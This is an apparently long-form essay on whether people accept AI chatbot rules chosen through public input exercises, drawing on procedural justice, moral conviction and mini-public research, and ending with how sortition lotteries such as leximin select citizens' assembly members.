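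Explaining the decision afterwards may also help, but losers are hard to convince. Esaiasson, a political scientist at the University of Gothenburg, and coauthors used a survey experiment and a real case to study how people respond when politicians listen to them, explain a decision or follow majority opinion. Listening and explaining increased acceptance more than following the majority did. But they worked only if people believed the politicians had paid attention, and people who disliked the policy rarely believed this.

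### Procedure and public policy

Most research on the fair process effect concerns decisions about one person, such as a litigant's case or an employee's pay. A default for everyone's chatbot is more like a public policy, because it affects many people at once and no single person can expect to change it.

Political scientists in Sweden tested the effect on such decisions in 28 experiments. In 18 of them, participants said whether they supported a policy, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools, and then read that it had been adopted or rejected. The decision might be made by voters in a referendum, elected politicians or expert officials, depending on the experiment.

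Another nine experiments involved real decisions. The researchers gave school classes an average of $290 each to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a class celebration, and randomly varied how each class decided. The last experiment asked a random sample of 1,001 Swedish adults about a local ban on begging, which was politically controversial at the time.

Participants rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to "accept and comply with the decision", both on seven-point scales. The researchers rescaled their variables to run from 0 to 1, so an effect of 0.10 equals 0.6 points on the original seven-point scales.

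The experiment with 312 adults whom the researchers recruited among travellers at Gothenburg's central station shows how the calculation works. Deciding by referendum instead of by officials raised process fairness by 0.285. Each full step in process fairness, from 0 to 1, went with an increase of 0.378 in acceptance. Multiplying the two gives the effect of a referendum through fairness:

0.285 × 0.378 = 0.108

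The referendum raised people's acceptance by 0.097 in total, including a small direct effect of −0.011. Getting the decision they wanted raised acceptance by 0.397, about four times as much. Of that, 0.323 was a direct effect and 0.074 came through process fairness, because winners thought the same process was fairer.

| What the researchers varied | People | Effect on process fairness | Effect on acceptance | Effect of winning on acceptance |
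|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious symbols: referendum instead of officials | 312 | 0.285 | 0.097 | 0.397 |
| Begging: referendum instead of local council | 1,001 | 0.123 | 0.024 | 0.416 |
| Class money: vote instead of expert | 214 | 0.273 | −0.040 | 0.262 |
| Class money: expert decides with or without a class discussion | 118 | 0.166 | 0.015 | 0.177 |
| Class money: vote with or without a class discussion | 96 | −0.038 | 0.014 | 0.364 |
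| Class money: neutral vote instead of an unfair second vote | 210 | 0.102 | 0.135 | 0.249 |

The researchers describe the effect of winning as about twice that of the procedure, but their detailed results suggest a bigger difference. In the 15 experiments that compared a direct vote with another way of deciding, the vote raised acceptance by a simple average of 0.06 (about a third of a point on the original scale), while winning raised it by 0.34 (about two points). In the begging experiment, which had the most representative sample, the effect of a referendum on acceptance was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

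Winning also affected people's ratings of the process in 25 of the 27 main experiments. In the begging experiment, getting the decision they preferred raised people's ratings of process fairness by 0.258, twice as much as holding a referendum did. If the same is true for AI values, an exercise in which most people win will get good ratings for its process partly because they won.

The Swedish analysis, however, estimates one effect of procedure for winners and losers together, so it can't show whether procedure mattered more to losers, as Brockner and Wiesenfeld would expect. If half the participants lost and a direct vote helped only them, the average effect of 0.06 would mean an effect of 0.12 on losers. That would still be only about a third of the average effect of winning.

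### Discussion or a vote

The table also bears on whether people accept a loss more easily after discussing the question or after voting on it. Mikael Persson, Peter Esaiasson and Mikael Gilljam (2013) compared discussion and voting in Swedish school classes. Some classes voted on the money, while others had an expert decide. In each group, some classes discussed the options first and others did not.

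The process seemed much fairer when the class voted than when the expert decided. Discussion raised perceived fairness by 0.166 when the expert decided but made no clear difference when the class voted, perhaps because pupils who can vote already have a say. Neither voting nor discussion clearly raised acceptance of the decision.

This result counts against the idea that deliberation wins over losers, but the evidence is limited. The experiment covered only twelve classes, about three for each combination of vote and discussion. Pupils who sit together all year also know one another's views better than strangers in an online exercise do. And a twenty-minute talk about a party is a weak test of what three weekends of argument, like those in Snohomish County, might achieve.

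Among changes within a voting procedure, only a blatant violation clearly affected acceptance. In some classes, the experimenters made pupils vote again, in favour of the option that had lost. Classes whose vote went ahead normally were more willing to accept the decision, by 0.135, a larger effect than that of almost any improvement the researchers tried. People may take a reasonable procedure for granted and react mainly when someone breaks it. If so, an AI developer who overrides a vote could lose more acceptance than a better interview or voting rule would gain.

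### Real losses and imagined ones

Several of the Swedish experiments used the same choice between charity and a class celebration, which some pupils only imagined and others made with real money. In two experiments where pupils imagined the choice, those who got their way were more accepting than those who didn't, by 0.51 and 0.53. The difference was between 0.16 and 0.26 in the three matching experiments with real classes.

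People may overestimate how much they would mind losing. The pupils in real classes also knew the people they lost to, had often heard their reasons, and had only about $13 each at stake. The researchers didn't randomly assign pupils to real or imagined decisions, so it isn't clear which of these explains the smaller gap. Still, the comparison is a useful check on Edelman and Klingefjord's prediction that real consequences would make people less satisfied with a moral graph. Some people who say they would reject a rule might get used to it.

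### The case for procedure

One defense of fair procedure against the Swedish results is that acceptance of a single policy is the wrong test. The Swedish researchers say that fair procedures may build long-term trust in authorities, even if they don't lead people to accept a particular decision. This fits the older finding that procedure matters most for opinions about institutions.

Another answer is that the researchers chose the procedures, and people may respond better to one they support. *Do governance reforms affect public acceptance* (2022), an article from ACES, a centre for European studies in Amsterdam, describes an experiment on glyphosate, a controversial weedkiller. Respondents said whether they wanted the authorities to allow it, then whether they would accept the opposite decision. They were more willing to accept that decision if it came from a procedure they supported.

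This supports letting participants agree on a counting method in advance. But the decision was hypothetical, and people may support a procedure partly because they expect it to give them what they want. Someone who prefers scientific experts to politicians may believe the experts agree with her about glyphosate. If they don't, she also learns something about the science, whereas Ruth wouldn't learn anything similar if a majority rejected her religious value.

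Neither answer is enough to support the strong claim that losers will accept almost anything from a fair process. But a procedure that people recognise as fair probably does make them somewhat more willing to accept a loss, especially one they don't care about deeply.

### People who lose elections

In an election, almost everyone who votes knows which side won, and many people lose repeatedly. *Losers' Consent* (2005), by Christopher Anderson, André Blais and colleagues, used surveys from democracies around the world to compare people who had voted for the winners with those who hadn't. Losers tended to be less satisfied with how democracy worked, but this gap did not appear in every country and was usually larger in newer democracies.

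Even elections, one of the best-established procedures for settling disagreement, leave a winner-loser gap in how people rate the system. That should lower expectations for a new procedure that most people have never heard of. But losing voters can rate the system lower than winners do and still give losers' consent by obeying the new government, paying their taxes and voting next time.

Losing voters also have practical reasons to consent. Their side may win the next election, and courts and constitutions limit what the winners can do to them until then. Most elections also cover many issues, so a voter whose party loses may still get some of the policies she wants. A public exercise on AI values doesn't automatically give Ruth any of these reasons.

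### Moral conviction

A preference about mobile phones in schools is easier to give up than a belief about right and wrong. In *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021) review research on moral convictions, which are attitudes that people see as reflecting their core beliefs about right and wrong. Researchers measure moral conviction by asking people, for example, how far their feelings on an issue are "connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions".

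The subject of a view doesn't by itself show whether the view is a moral conviction. One person may support legal abortion mainly as a safeguard against an unwanted pregnancy, and another may oppose it mainly because her church does. Even in an exercise about abortion, organisers would therefore have to ask each participant whether her view is a moral conviction.

People tend to treat their moral convictions as facts. Across 21 issues in three studies, people with stronger moral convictions on an issue were more likely to see their position as objectively true (r = 0.50). They are also harder to sway with information about what most people think. If Ruth holds her religious value this way, she would take the news that most participants found another card wiser only as information about their opinions.

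### A Supreme Court ruling

In 2006, the US Supreme Court's decision in *Gonzales v. Oregon* left states free to allow physician-assisted suicide. To test how people responded to the decision, researchers planned to survey a nationally representative sample several times, along with extra participants from Oregon, according to Grantome, a database of research grants. The repeated surveys matter because losing can change what people say about an institution.

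*Gut Reactions* reports on a nationally representative sample of 727 Americans, who said how much they trusted the Supreme Court to rule on assisted suicide. People with stronger moral convictions about the issue trusted the Court less, while more religious people trusted it more. Both effects could apply to the same person, so an AI developer shouldn't assume that religious participants will be the ones who reject a result.

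After the ruling, moral conviction predicted people's reactions better than their earlier opinion of the Court did. Skitka and colleagues report that opponents of assisted suicide with strong moral convictions tended to see the decision as unfair and not binding, regardless of how legitimate they had considered the Court beforehand. Supporters with strong convictions saw it as fair and binding. Researchers found the same pattern when the Court ruled that laws against same-sex marriage were unconstitutional.

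Everyone in these surveys was reacting to the same Court, but some experiments have varied the procedure. Skitka and colleagues describe one in which a group made a decision about a donation to a charity that agreed or disagreed with participants' position on abortion. Some participants had a voice in the decision and others didn't. Participants thought having a voice was fairer, but among those with strong moral convictions, only the charity's position affected whether they found the decision fair. People with strong moral convictions who lost could therefore think the process was fair and still think the result was unfair.

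Other experiments suggest that even gross violations of procedure can have no effect on how fair people find an outcome. In a study by Skitka and Houston (2001), participants read about a criminal defendant who was either executed after a trial or killed by vigilantes. Participants who believed the defendant was guilty found the death equally fair either way, and those who believed the defendant was innocent found it equally unfair. Whether there had been a trial affected participants' judgement only when guilt was unclear.

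A morally offensive decision can also make people behave worse in unrelated matters. Mullen and Nadler (2008) had participants read about a trial whose verdict supported, opposed or had nothing to do with their moral convictions, and gave them a pen to fill in a questionnaire. Participants were more likely to steal the pen after a verdict that opposed their convictions than after one that supported them. Users offended by a chatbot's answer on one subject might similarly start ignoring its rules on others, though nobody seems to have tested this.

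### How far the moral exception goes

Jaime Napier and Tom Tyler questioned these findings and re-examined the theory behind them in *Does Moral Conviction Really Override Concerns About Procedural Justice?* (2008). Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen replied in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness* (2008) that moral conviction does override procedure. But they said people with strong convictions react "primarily" to whether they got the morally right outcome, and accepted that people's earlier opinion of the procedure sometimes still matters.

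The "often" in the reply's title seems about right. Moral conviction weakens the fair process effect, sometimes almost to nothing, but the evidence doesn't show that procedure never matters to people with moral convictions. Part of the dispute comes from when people were asked to rate the procedure. Someone who hates a ruling may decide afterwards that the procedure was unfair, so ratings collected after the ruling make procedure and acceptance look more closely connected than they were. Ratings collected before the ruling avoid this problem.

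It is also unclear whether people with deep commitments still give credit for a fair process. In the abortion charity experiment, having a voice made the process seem fairer to them. Mayer, Greenbaum and colleagues (2009), in *When do fair procedures not matter?*, found the opposite in two studies with 108 and 277 people. When an outcome violated a central part of someone's identity, having a voice made neither the process nor the outcome seem fairer. The Christian participant who wanted ChatGPT to support only her own faith could fit either pattern.

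*Morality and Justice*, a handbook chapter by Skitka and others, suggests that the studies differ so much because people judge fairness differently depending on what they want at the time. If they mainly want money, they look for rewards that match contributions. If they mainly want respect or a secure place in a group, they care about how others treat them. If they have a moral stake in the result, they ask whether the authorities made the right decision. Research on pay and layoffs mostly involves money and respect, so it is a poor guide to how people will react when a chatbot's rules offend their conscience.

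For a public exercise, this means that the average rating of fairness can improve without helping the people who object most. Suppose that 100 people lose, and that 30 of them hold their value as a moral conviction. A better process raises the share who call the result fair from 40% to 80% among the other 70, but leaves it at 20% among the 30. The number of losers who call the result fair rises from 34 to 62, but 24 of the 30 with a moral conviction still think it unfair.

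### What carries over to AI values

An AI system's default combines features of all these cases. It applies to everyone, like a policy, but Ruth meets it in a private conversation, like an employee hearing from a manager. She may also see it as a moral matter, which pay and class parties usually are not. The Swedish experiments and the research on moral conviction are probably the closest parallels, and they are also where fair procedure helped least.

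It is hard to predict how the stakes will change Ruth's reaction. Much of the evidence for the fair process effect comes from people with a lot to lose, including some who lost their jobs. But survey experiments in Switzerland and the United States found that giving the public a voice made no difference to people's reactions when the issue was important to them. German researchers have argued almost the reverse, that people want direct control over the questions that matter most to them and accept decisions on lesser questions regardless of how they are made. The stakes for Ruth are small in any one conversation, but she may consider them enormous across millions of conversations with other people.

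Ruth could also run into the chatbot's default every week, whereas a litigant hears a verdict once. She might get used to it, as people do with many rules they opposed, or each answer might remind her that she lost. None of the studies here followed people through repeated contact with a rule they had voted against. A developer could do so by asking losing participants about the same default after a day, a month and a year of using the chatbot.

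Courts and governments can also enforce their decisions, so it makes sense to ask losers whether they will comply. An AI developer has nothing comparable to enforce against Ruth. The default restricts the chatbot, and she can switch to another one, complain publicly or write a prompt that gets around the default. She could also call the result unfair but keep using the product because it is convenient. Researchers would therefore need to replace questions about compliance with questions about what people can do, such as whether they would support a campaign to change the rule. Where a school or employer requires a particular chatbot, leaving is harder and the comparison with government is closer.

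The biggest difference from elections is that a losing participant has no set date on which she can try again. Developers can set one, and they can say in advance what evidence would reopen a question. That would help people whose value might gain support over time, but it would do little for a permanent minority, who can expect to keep losing on the same question. Ruth might accept losing on the abortion prompt more easily if she could win on something else she cares about, or if the rules protected her ability to get religious guidance in her own conversations whichever card came first.

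## How people who did not take part judge the result

Ruth at least had an interview and a vote. Most of the chatbot's users had neither, since the exercises on AI values have involved hundreds or thousands of people and a popular chatbot has many millions of users. Suppose Miriam, who belongs to Ruth's church and shares her value, reads in the news that a sample of the public chose a chatbot's rules and that religious guidance lost. A developer has more reason to care about Miriam's reaction than Ruth's, because many more people are in Miriam's position.

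Political scientists have studied reactions like Miriam's, but the mini-publics in their research advised governments on ordinary political questions. In the experiments, people usually read on a screen about an invented decision. That is fairly close to how Miriam would learn about an exercise she had no part in, though it would be a poor way to study people who took part.

### Why participants' ratings may not carry over

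Participants have reasons to judge the result generously that outsiders lack. Someone who was paid for a long interview may want to think the time was well spent. People in the moral graph trial also saw the cards and read reasons for other people's values, while Miriam would see only a headline. She is more like the people in Fulay and colleagues' experiment who saw only the result.

Past participants think better of mini-publics than other people do. Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024), in *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?*, surveyed 6,057 people in the United States, Ireland and Finland, using quotas for gender, age, education and region. On a seven-point scale, respondents rated how appropriate mini-publics are for involving citizens in political decisions. The 264 who said they had taken part in one averaged 5.53, and the rest averaged 4.82. The difference is about half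 a standard deviation, but taking part may not have caused all of it, because people who already like such events are more likely to accept an invitation.

Many outsiders also have no basis for judging the result. About half of the Americans and 40% of the Irish in the survey had never heard of mini-publics, even though Ireland's government has run several well-publicised ones. A developer that announces "a representative sample of the public chose these rules" can't assume that readers know what this involves.

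### Seeing the members as "like me"

Outsiders can't check a mini-public's work in detail, but they can ask whether its members are like them. Researchers tested how much this matters in Northern Ireland, where 49 residents had spent a day in March 2019 discussing whether the region should stay in the United Kingdom or join a united Ireland. The researchers described the event to a quota sample of 1,018 people who had not been there. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how accurate it was to say that the members were like them, had similar experiences and came from a similar background. The members averaged 6.1, compared with 2.5 for Northern Ireland's politicians on the same questions.

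After giving these ratings, respondents learned that the members had, on average, preferred staying in the United Kingdom. For each extra point of similarity, respondents were 0.57 points more willing to accept this outcome, also on a scale from 0 to 10. This estimate controls for how much respondents themselves wanted to stay, which made almost no difference to their acceptance.

This result is odd, given how strongly winning affected acceptance in the Swedish experiments. Perhaps people had little to accept, because the mini-public was an academic project with no power over the region's future. A nationalist could "accept" its outcome just by believing that the researchers had reported it correctly. The similarity ratings also weren't randomised. People who like the idea of ordinary citizens giving advice may see the members as similar to themselves for that reason, so persuading Miriam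 that the sample resembles her might not make her more willing to accept its choice.

Respondents wanted the group to include both sides. Unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, rated the importance of including unionists at 8.7 out of 10 and of including nationalists at 7.8. Nationalists rated the importance of including their own side at 8.4 and of including unionists at 7.9. Miriam might therefore be reassured to learn that religious people took part, even if they were outnumbered.

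But discussion can weaken this bond. Goldberg and colleagues describe the philosopher Cristina Lafont's objection that outsiders never know whether the members share their values, especially once the members have changed their minds. If the stories in the moral graph trial convince Ruth that the winning card is wiser than her own, the organisers can count her as satisfied. But Miriam hasn't read the stories, and the person in the sample who was most like her no longer agrees with her.

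### Outsiders who lose

In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) ran an online experiment with 1,309 Irish adults. The sample had quotas for gender and region but included too few older and less educated people. Participants first said whether Ireland should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week. All of them then read about an invented decision that went against their view, made either by parliament or by voters in a referendum.

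A third of the participants read that no mini-public had been involved. Another third read that a mini-public had recommended the policy they opposed, or rejected the one they supported, and that the final decision had followed its advice. The rest read that a mini-public had agreed with them but that parliament or the voters had overruled it. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 10, how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision. The averages below are calculated from the published regression results.

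| | Fairness: parliament | Fairness: referendum | Acceptance: parliament | Acceptance: referendum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mini-public | 4.7 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Mini-public opposed the participant; advice followed | 5.9 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| Mini-public agreed with the participant; advice overruled | 5.0 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 7.0 |

Averaged over the two ways of deciding, a mini-public whose advice was followed raised perceived fairness by 0.96 points and acceptance by 0.58. When its advice was overruled, perceived fairness rose by 0.45 and acceptance by 0.14, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A referendum raised both more, by 1.49 and 1.17. Losers in Ireland apparently preferred a vote of the whole country to the judgement of a small, well-informed group, which is a problem for developers, who can recruit a sample much more easily than they can ballot all their users.

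Every participant in the experiment lost, so any mini-public whose advice was followed had disagreed with them. The experiment therefore can't show whether people were impressed that someone had followed the advice or that a group of ordinary citizens had studied the question and reached the opposite view. If it was the second, a developer would do better to tell Miriam how the sample reached its view than to stress that it did what the sample wanted.

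The mini-public had an effect only among people who rated their trust in politicians at 5 or lower out of 10. By analogy, public input might help a developer most with people who distrust AI companies. But those people would usually rely on the company's own account of the exercise, whereas Irish journalists have covered the state's assemblies for years.

At the end of the survey, 22% of participants could not say correctly whether a mini-public had been involved, and 40% got the final decision wrong, so some may not have noticed that they had lost. The results were similar among the roughly 40% who remembered everything. But participants had read the description only minutes earlier, in a survey that screened out inattentive people. Outside a survey, many users would never hear of the exercise. If a fifth of users learned about it and their fairness ratings rose by 0.96 points, the average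 across all users would rise by only 0.19.

### When the government ignores the advice

In Ireland, a mini-public that was overruled did little good but no harm. In an experiment in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022) found that an overruled mini-public can do harm (*Can the use of minipublics backfire?*). The 3,102 participants came from an opt-in survey panel that over-represented men and people who were older, more educated or more interested in politics.

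Participants ranked eight transport policies and then read invented newspaper articles. In some versions, 50 randomly selected citizens met to advise the Flemish government on spending an extra €10 million on transport, and recommended two of the eight policies. The government adopted both, one or neither, replacing any it rejected with policies of its own choice. In the comparison version, the government decided after internal discussion.

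When the government adopted both recommendations, participants rated the process 0.64 points fairer on a seven-point scale than when it had decided alone, and were 0.45 points more willing to accept the decision. When it adopted neither, they rated the process 0.64 points less fair than when it had decided alone, and were 0.53 points less willing to accept the decision. Their trust in the government also fell by about a quarter of a point. The results were similar when compared with a government that had consulted experts and interest groups.

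Adopting only one of the two recommendations seems to have been worse than consulting nobody, with ratings 0.15 to 0.32 points lower depending on the measure. Van Dijk and Lefevere had not predicted an effect in either direction, so this result is less secure than the others. It is also the most relevant to AI, because partial adoption is common. They cite an OECD count in which about half of 55 mini-publics had only some of their recommendations carried out. OpenAI likewise adopted some of the changes it drew from public input and deferred or rejected others. If AI users react like Flemish newspaper readers, they might have thought OpenAI fairer had it consulted nobody.

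I doubt the effect would carry over in full. The Flemish articles described a formal recommendation to a government, whereas OpenAI's participants ranked chatbot responses and made no joint recommendation. OpenAI also gave reasons for setting proposals aside, and the Flemish experiment did not test whether an explanation weakens the reaction.

It isn't clear why ignoring a mini-public's advice reduced acceptance in Flanders but not in Ireland. One possible explanation is that the overruled mini-public in Ireland had always taken the participant's side. Knowing that careful fellow citizens agreed with her may make a participant feel that her view at least got a proper hearing. In Flanders, the mini-public's recommendations were random, so people had no such consolation on average. The Irish are also used to seeing their government adopt some recommendations and drop others. It is less likely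 that the results differed because the Irish participants had all lost. In Flanders, the drop in acceptance seemed largest among people who disliked the policies the government adopted, so a sample of losers should have reacted more strongly.

The Flemish researchers also varied the result to check whether a good process still had benefits among people who disliked the outcome. When the government followed all the advice, participants found the process fairer regardless of how much they liked the policies. But the increase in acceptance was not statistically significant among people who got policies they strongly disliked. Miriam might similarly agree that the developer had behaved well but be no more willing to accept its rule.

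### Which features outsiders prefer

In *Catching the 'Deliberative Wave'?*, Goldberg and Bächtiger (2022) asked 2,039 German residents to compare different designs for mini-publics. They weighted the sample to match the population by age, gender, education and region. After watching a short video on the subject, each person saw six pairs of imaginary mini-publics and picked the better of each pair. The researchers varied nine features randomly and independently, including how the members were chosen, how large the group was, how big its majority was and what it decided. This let them estimate how much each feature changed a design's chance of being picked.

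Respondents preferred random selection to volunteers, large groups to small ones and clear majorities to narrow ones. They wanted mini-publics to advise rather than make binding decisions, and to include politicians as well as citizens. They were also about 6.5 percentage points more likely to pick a mini-public if its decision matched their own view. This implies that they would pick a design with a welcome decision over one with an unwelcome decision about 56.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% if the decision made no difference. Agreement with the decision and group size were the most influential of the nine features.

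This effect is hard to compare with the seemingly larger effect of winning in the Swedish experiments, because the German respondents were picking the better of two designs, not living with a decision. They had eight other features to consider, and nobody told them that the decision would apply to them. I trust these figures as a guide to which designs people like, but much less as a measure of how people would react to losing.

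Goldberg and colleagues repeated the exercise in the three-country survey and found similar preferences. Respondents were 4.1 percentage points less likely to pick a mini-public if its decisions were binding than if it advised elected officials, and 5.7 points more likely to pick one if it included politicians and other stakeholders. People also found mini-publics more suitable for climate change than for immigration, except in Ireland. The researchers suggest that people may prefer mini-publics where common ground seems possible, which would be a drawback for questions like the Christian girl's.

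The moral graph trial fits some of these preferences better than others. It had 500 participants, the size described as large in the three-country survey. But each link in the graph rested on about 15 of them on average, and a simple majority was enough to make a link, according to the paper. An outsider who likes large groups and clear majorities might be less impressed by the trial's size after learning this.

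Outsiders want mini-publics to be advisory, but this does not mean they want a company to have the last word. The surveys asked about mini-publics that advise elected officials or give advice before a referendum. Voters can remove officials who ignore good advice, but a chatbot's users have no vote on who runs the company.

### People who are dissatisfied with politics

Evidence from Germany is mixed on whether mini-publics can win back people who have lost faith in politics, as their supporters often hope. Goldberg and Bächtiger found that people dissatisfied with democracy rated mini-publics slightly lower than satisfied people, at 4.16 against 4.36 on a seven-point scale, while people with populist views rated them slightly higher than others. Dissatisfied people objected less to binding decisions, but they were mostly indifferent rather than in favour. They cared as much as anyone else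 about whether the decision matched their own view.

Pilet, Bol and colleagues (2023) used representative samples from 15 Western European countries to study who supports citizens' assemblies selected by lot, and why, in *Public support for deliberative citizens’ assemblies selected through sortition*. They see some potential for these assemblies to re-engage people who have turned away from politics. But support often depended on people expecting a policy they favoured, which suggests that some supporters would not accept a result they disliked.

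If a developer asks the public beforehand whether a representative sample should choose its model's values, Miriam may say yes because she expects most people to share her respect for religion. Her answer would be weak evidence that she will accept the sample's choice once she knows it. Researchers could ask her what she expects the sample to decide, then ask about the procedure again after she learns the result.

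### When AI runs the process

In public exercises on AI values, unlike in most mini-publics, AI often does much of the work, including interviewing participants, summarising their views and drafting rules.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) tested how outsiders feel about using AI to help run public discussions. In February 2025 they surveyed 1,850 German adults, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each person read about six tasks involved in running a discussion, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or translating. The researchers randomly attributed three to AI and three to humans. After each task, respondents said how interested they would be in taking part and rated the quality of the process on five statements, including that it ensured a fair discussion and that they trusted it.

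When AI did the task, quality ratings fell by 0.29 points (about 0.22 standard deviations), and interest in taking part fell by 0.30 points. In the Irish experiment, adding a mini-public to the decision raised ratings of process fairness by 0.27 standard deviations on average. The comparison is rough because the measures and countries differ, but having AI run the exercise could cancel much of the improvement in non-participants' ratings that comes from involving the public.

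People were especially reluctant to have AI summarise contributions, organise arguments and combine opinions, which are the tasks AI tends to do in exercises on AI values. They were about as happy with AI as with humans for checking facts. The twelve tasks did not include AI interviewing. The researchers also did not test a process in which AI handles almost every step, or one in which a company uses its own model to ask people how that model should behave. Outsiders could reasonably find this last process more troubling than an AI translator.

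The penalty was larger among people who worry about AI. The published coefficients imply a drop in quality of about 0.48 points for someone one standard deviation above average in perceived risk, and about 0.10 points for someone one standard deviation below. In the Collective Dialogues project, people who were more concerned than excited about AI were much less likely to support the policy on medical advice. The people most likely to dislike a model's rules may therefore also trust an AI-run process least.

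This could also make participants look more satisfied than the public would be. If people who distrust AI are less willing to join, the remaining participants will be friendlier to it, even if the sample matches the population on age, sex and party. Experience may also change people's minds. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite research in which people were more satisfied with AI facilitation than with human facilitation, and suggest that trying it may make people more supportive. Their own respondents only read about it, as Miriam would. So people who have talked to an AI interviewer can rate it highly while people who have only heard of one have doubts.

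### Who should decide how an AI system behaves

The preferred decision-maker varied across these studies. The Irish losers rated a referendum highest. Respondents in Germany and in the three-country survey wanted citizens to work with politicians. In the content moderation study by Pan and colleagues, Facebook users considered experts more legitimate than a jury of ordinary users. People may want different decision-makers for different questions. For example, they may want experts to decide how a chatbot should describe the risks of an abortion, and a wider public to decide whether it should bring up religion.

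A survey in which people choose between companies, governments, experts and citizens would miss such combinations. It also wouldn't show whether someone chose "citizens" on principle or because she expected citizens to agree with her.

An experiment could separate them. Researchers could show users the same chatbot rule and randomly attribute it to company staff, a panel of experts, a representative sample of the public, or staff who had overruled such a sample. They would ask users for their own views beforehand, then show some a rule that matches their view and others a rule that goes against it. Users would rate the fairness of the process and of the rule separately, and say whether they would support a campaign to change the rule. The version in which staff overrule the sample is worth including because Irish and Flemish readers reacted differently to ignored advice, and because developers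 have so far kept the right to ignore it.

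## How representative samples are drawn and what they leave out

If a developer tells Miriam, the churchgoer who reads about a public exercise in the news, that a representative sample chose the chatbot's rules, she should ask which traits the organisers matched. A sample can have the right shares of women, pensioners and Republicans and still include hardly anyone who holds her religious value. The fewer such people it includes, the less anyone can learn about how they felt when their value lost.

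### Three ways to recruit a sample

The moral graph trial used the quickest method, a quota sample from a paid online panel. Researchers set a quota for each group, and a company such as Prolific admits people from its list of participants until every quota is full. According to the paper, the trial's quotas covered age, sex and political affiliation. But everyone in the sample had already chosen to do online studies, and quotas can't correct for the ways such people differ from others of the same age, sex and party.

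Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually write to thousands of random addresses, then pick members from the volunteers by a lottery with quotas, as in Snohomish County. The letters reach people who would never join an online panel, though they still have to volunteer.

Researchers draw a probability sample at random, giving everyone in the population a known chance of selection. On average, such a sample matches the population even on traits that nobody thought to measure, such as distrust of AI companies. This works only if the people selected take part. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) report in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* that typically only 2 to 5% of people invited to citizens' assemblies are willing to take part.

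*Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) points out that a purely random draw can also be lopsided when the group is small. If half the population has a degree, a random panel of 40 will have between 14 and 26 graduates about 95% of the time. Quotas remove most of this variation, but only for the traits they cover.

### From the population to the panel

Climate Assembly UK, a national assembly that met in 2020, lost people at every stage.

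| Stage | Number of people | Who drops out on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Population | All UK residents aged 16 and over | |
| Invited | About 60,000, in 30,000 households | People without a postal address, and everyone the draw misses |
| Pool of volunteers | 1,715 | People who ignore the letter, aren't interested or can't make the dates |
| Selected | 110 | Mostly volunteers from groups with plenty of volunteers |
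| Members | 108 | People who withdraw |

Climate Assembly UK's organisers tried to correct for some of these losses. They sent 80% of their letters to random addresses across the country and the other 20% to random addresses in the most deprived areas, where they expected fewer replies.

Only about 3% of the people invited volunteered. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues compared the volunteers with respondents to a general population survey and estimated that highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people were more likely to volunteer.

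Climate Assembly UK's *The Assembly members* lists concern about climate change as one of seven traits that the organisers matched to the population. People who were not at all concerned should have had 6.5 of the 110 seats, but only four volunteered. These figures imply that roughly 1 in 900 of the unconcerned people who got a letter volunteered, compared with 1 in 35 of everyone who got one. The lottery could select only from volunteers, and the four unconcerned people who came forward may not have been typical of the rest.

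Panels also lose people after the draw. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) examines 25 assemblies and finds that some groups drop out more than others. A panel that met every quota when it was drawn can therefore miss some of them when it meets.

Online panels lose people at similar points, but their largest loss is the millions of people who never join, and this loss is harder to see. Researchers on Prolific know how many participants failed an attention check, but they don't know how the site's members differ from everyone else, whereas organisers who send letters at least know how many people never replied.

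### How the lottery fills the seats

Sortition means selection by lottery, and assemblies now often use software to run the lottery. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) designed one widely used method, described in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*. The organisers first set quotas, for example between 19 and 21 women on a panel of 40. They also want every volunteer to have the same chance of a seat. The two aims conflict because a group with few volunteers can fill its seats only if each of them has a higher chance of selection.

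Older software picked people one at a time and avoided choices that seemed likely to break a quota later. It met the quotas but did not control each volunteer's chance of being picked. In one real assembly, 312 volunteers competed for 35 seats, an average chance of 11.2%, but the software gave at least one of them a chance of 0.32% or less. The people it rarely picked tended to belong to several overrepresented groups at once.

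The newer method follows a rule called leximin, which makes the lowest chance of selection as high as the quotas allow, then the second-lowest, and so on. For example, suppose six people volunteer for a panel of two, which must have one religious and one non-religious member, and one member with a degree and one without.

| Volunteer | Religious | Degree | Chance if all valid panels are equally likely | Chance under leximin |
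|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | 40% | 33% |
| Ann | Yes | Yes | 40% | 33% |
| Carl | No | No | 40% | 33% |
| Dev | No | No | 40% | 33% |
| Emma | No | Yes | 20% | 33% |
| Frank | Yes | No | 20% | 33% |

Only five pairs meet the quotas. Ruth or Ann can sit with Carl or Dev, which makes four pairs, and Emma can sit with Frank. If each pair is equally likely, Emma and Frank each have a 20% chance of being chosen, and the others each have a 40% chance.

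Leximin gives Emma and Frank's pair a higher chance, q. The other four people share the remaining draws, and each of them appears in half of those, so each has a chance of (1 − q)/2. The lowest chance is as high as possible when the two are equal:

q = (1 − q)/2, so q = 1/3

Everyone now has the same chance of a seat, but that isn't always possible. If Dev were religious and had a degree, only four pairs would meet the quotas: Carl with Ruth, Ann or Dev, and Emma with Frank. The best lottery gives each pair a 25% chance. Carl is in three of the four pairs, so he has a 75% chance of a seat, and each of the others has a 25% chance.

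Real pools have far too many valid panels to list. The software starts with a small set of panels and calculates the fairest chances of selection that set allows. It keeps adding the panel that would improve fairness most until no panel would help, then draws one panel at random using the resulting chances. For the assembly with 312 volunteers, leximin raised the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer to 6.7%. Across ten assemblies, the lowest chance was between 26% and 65% of the average.

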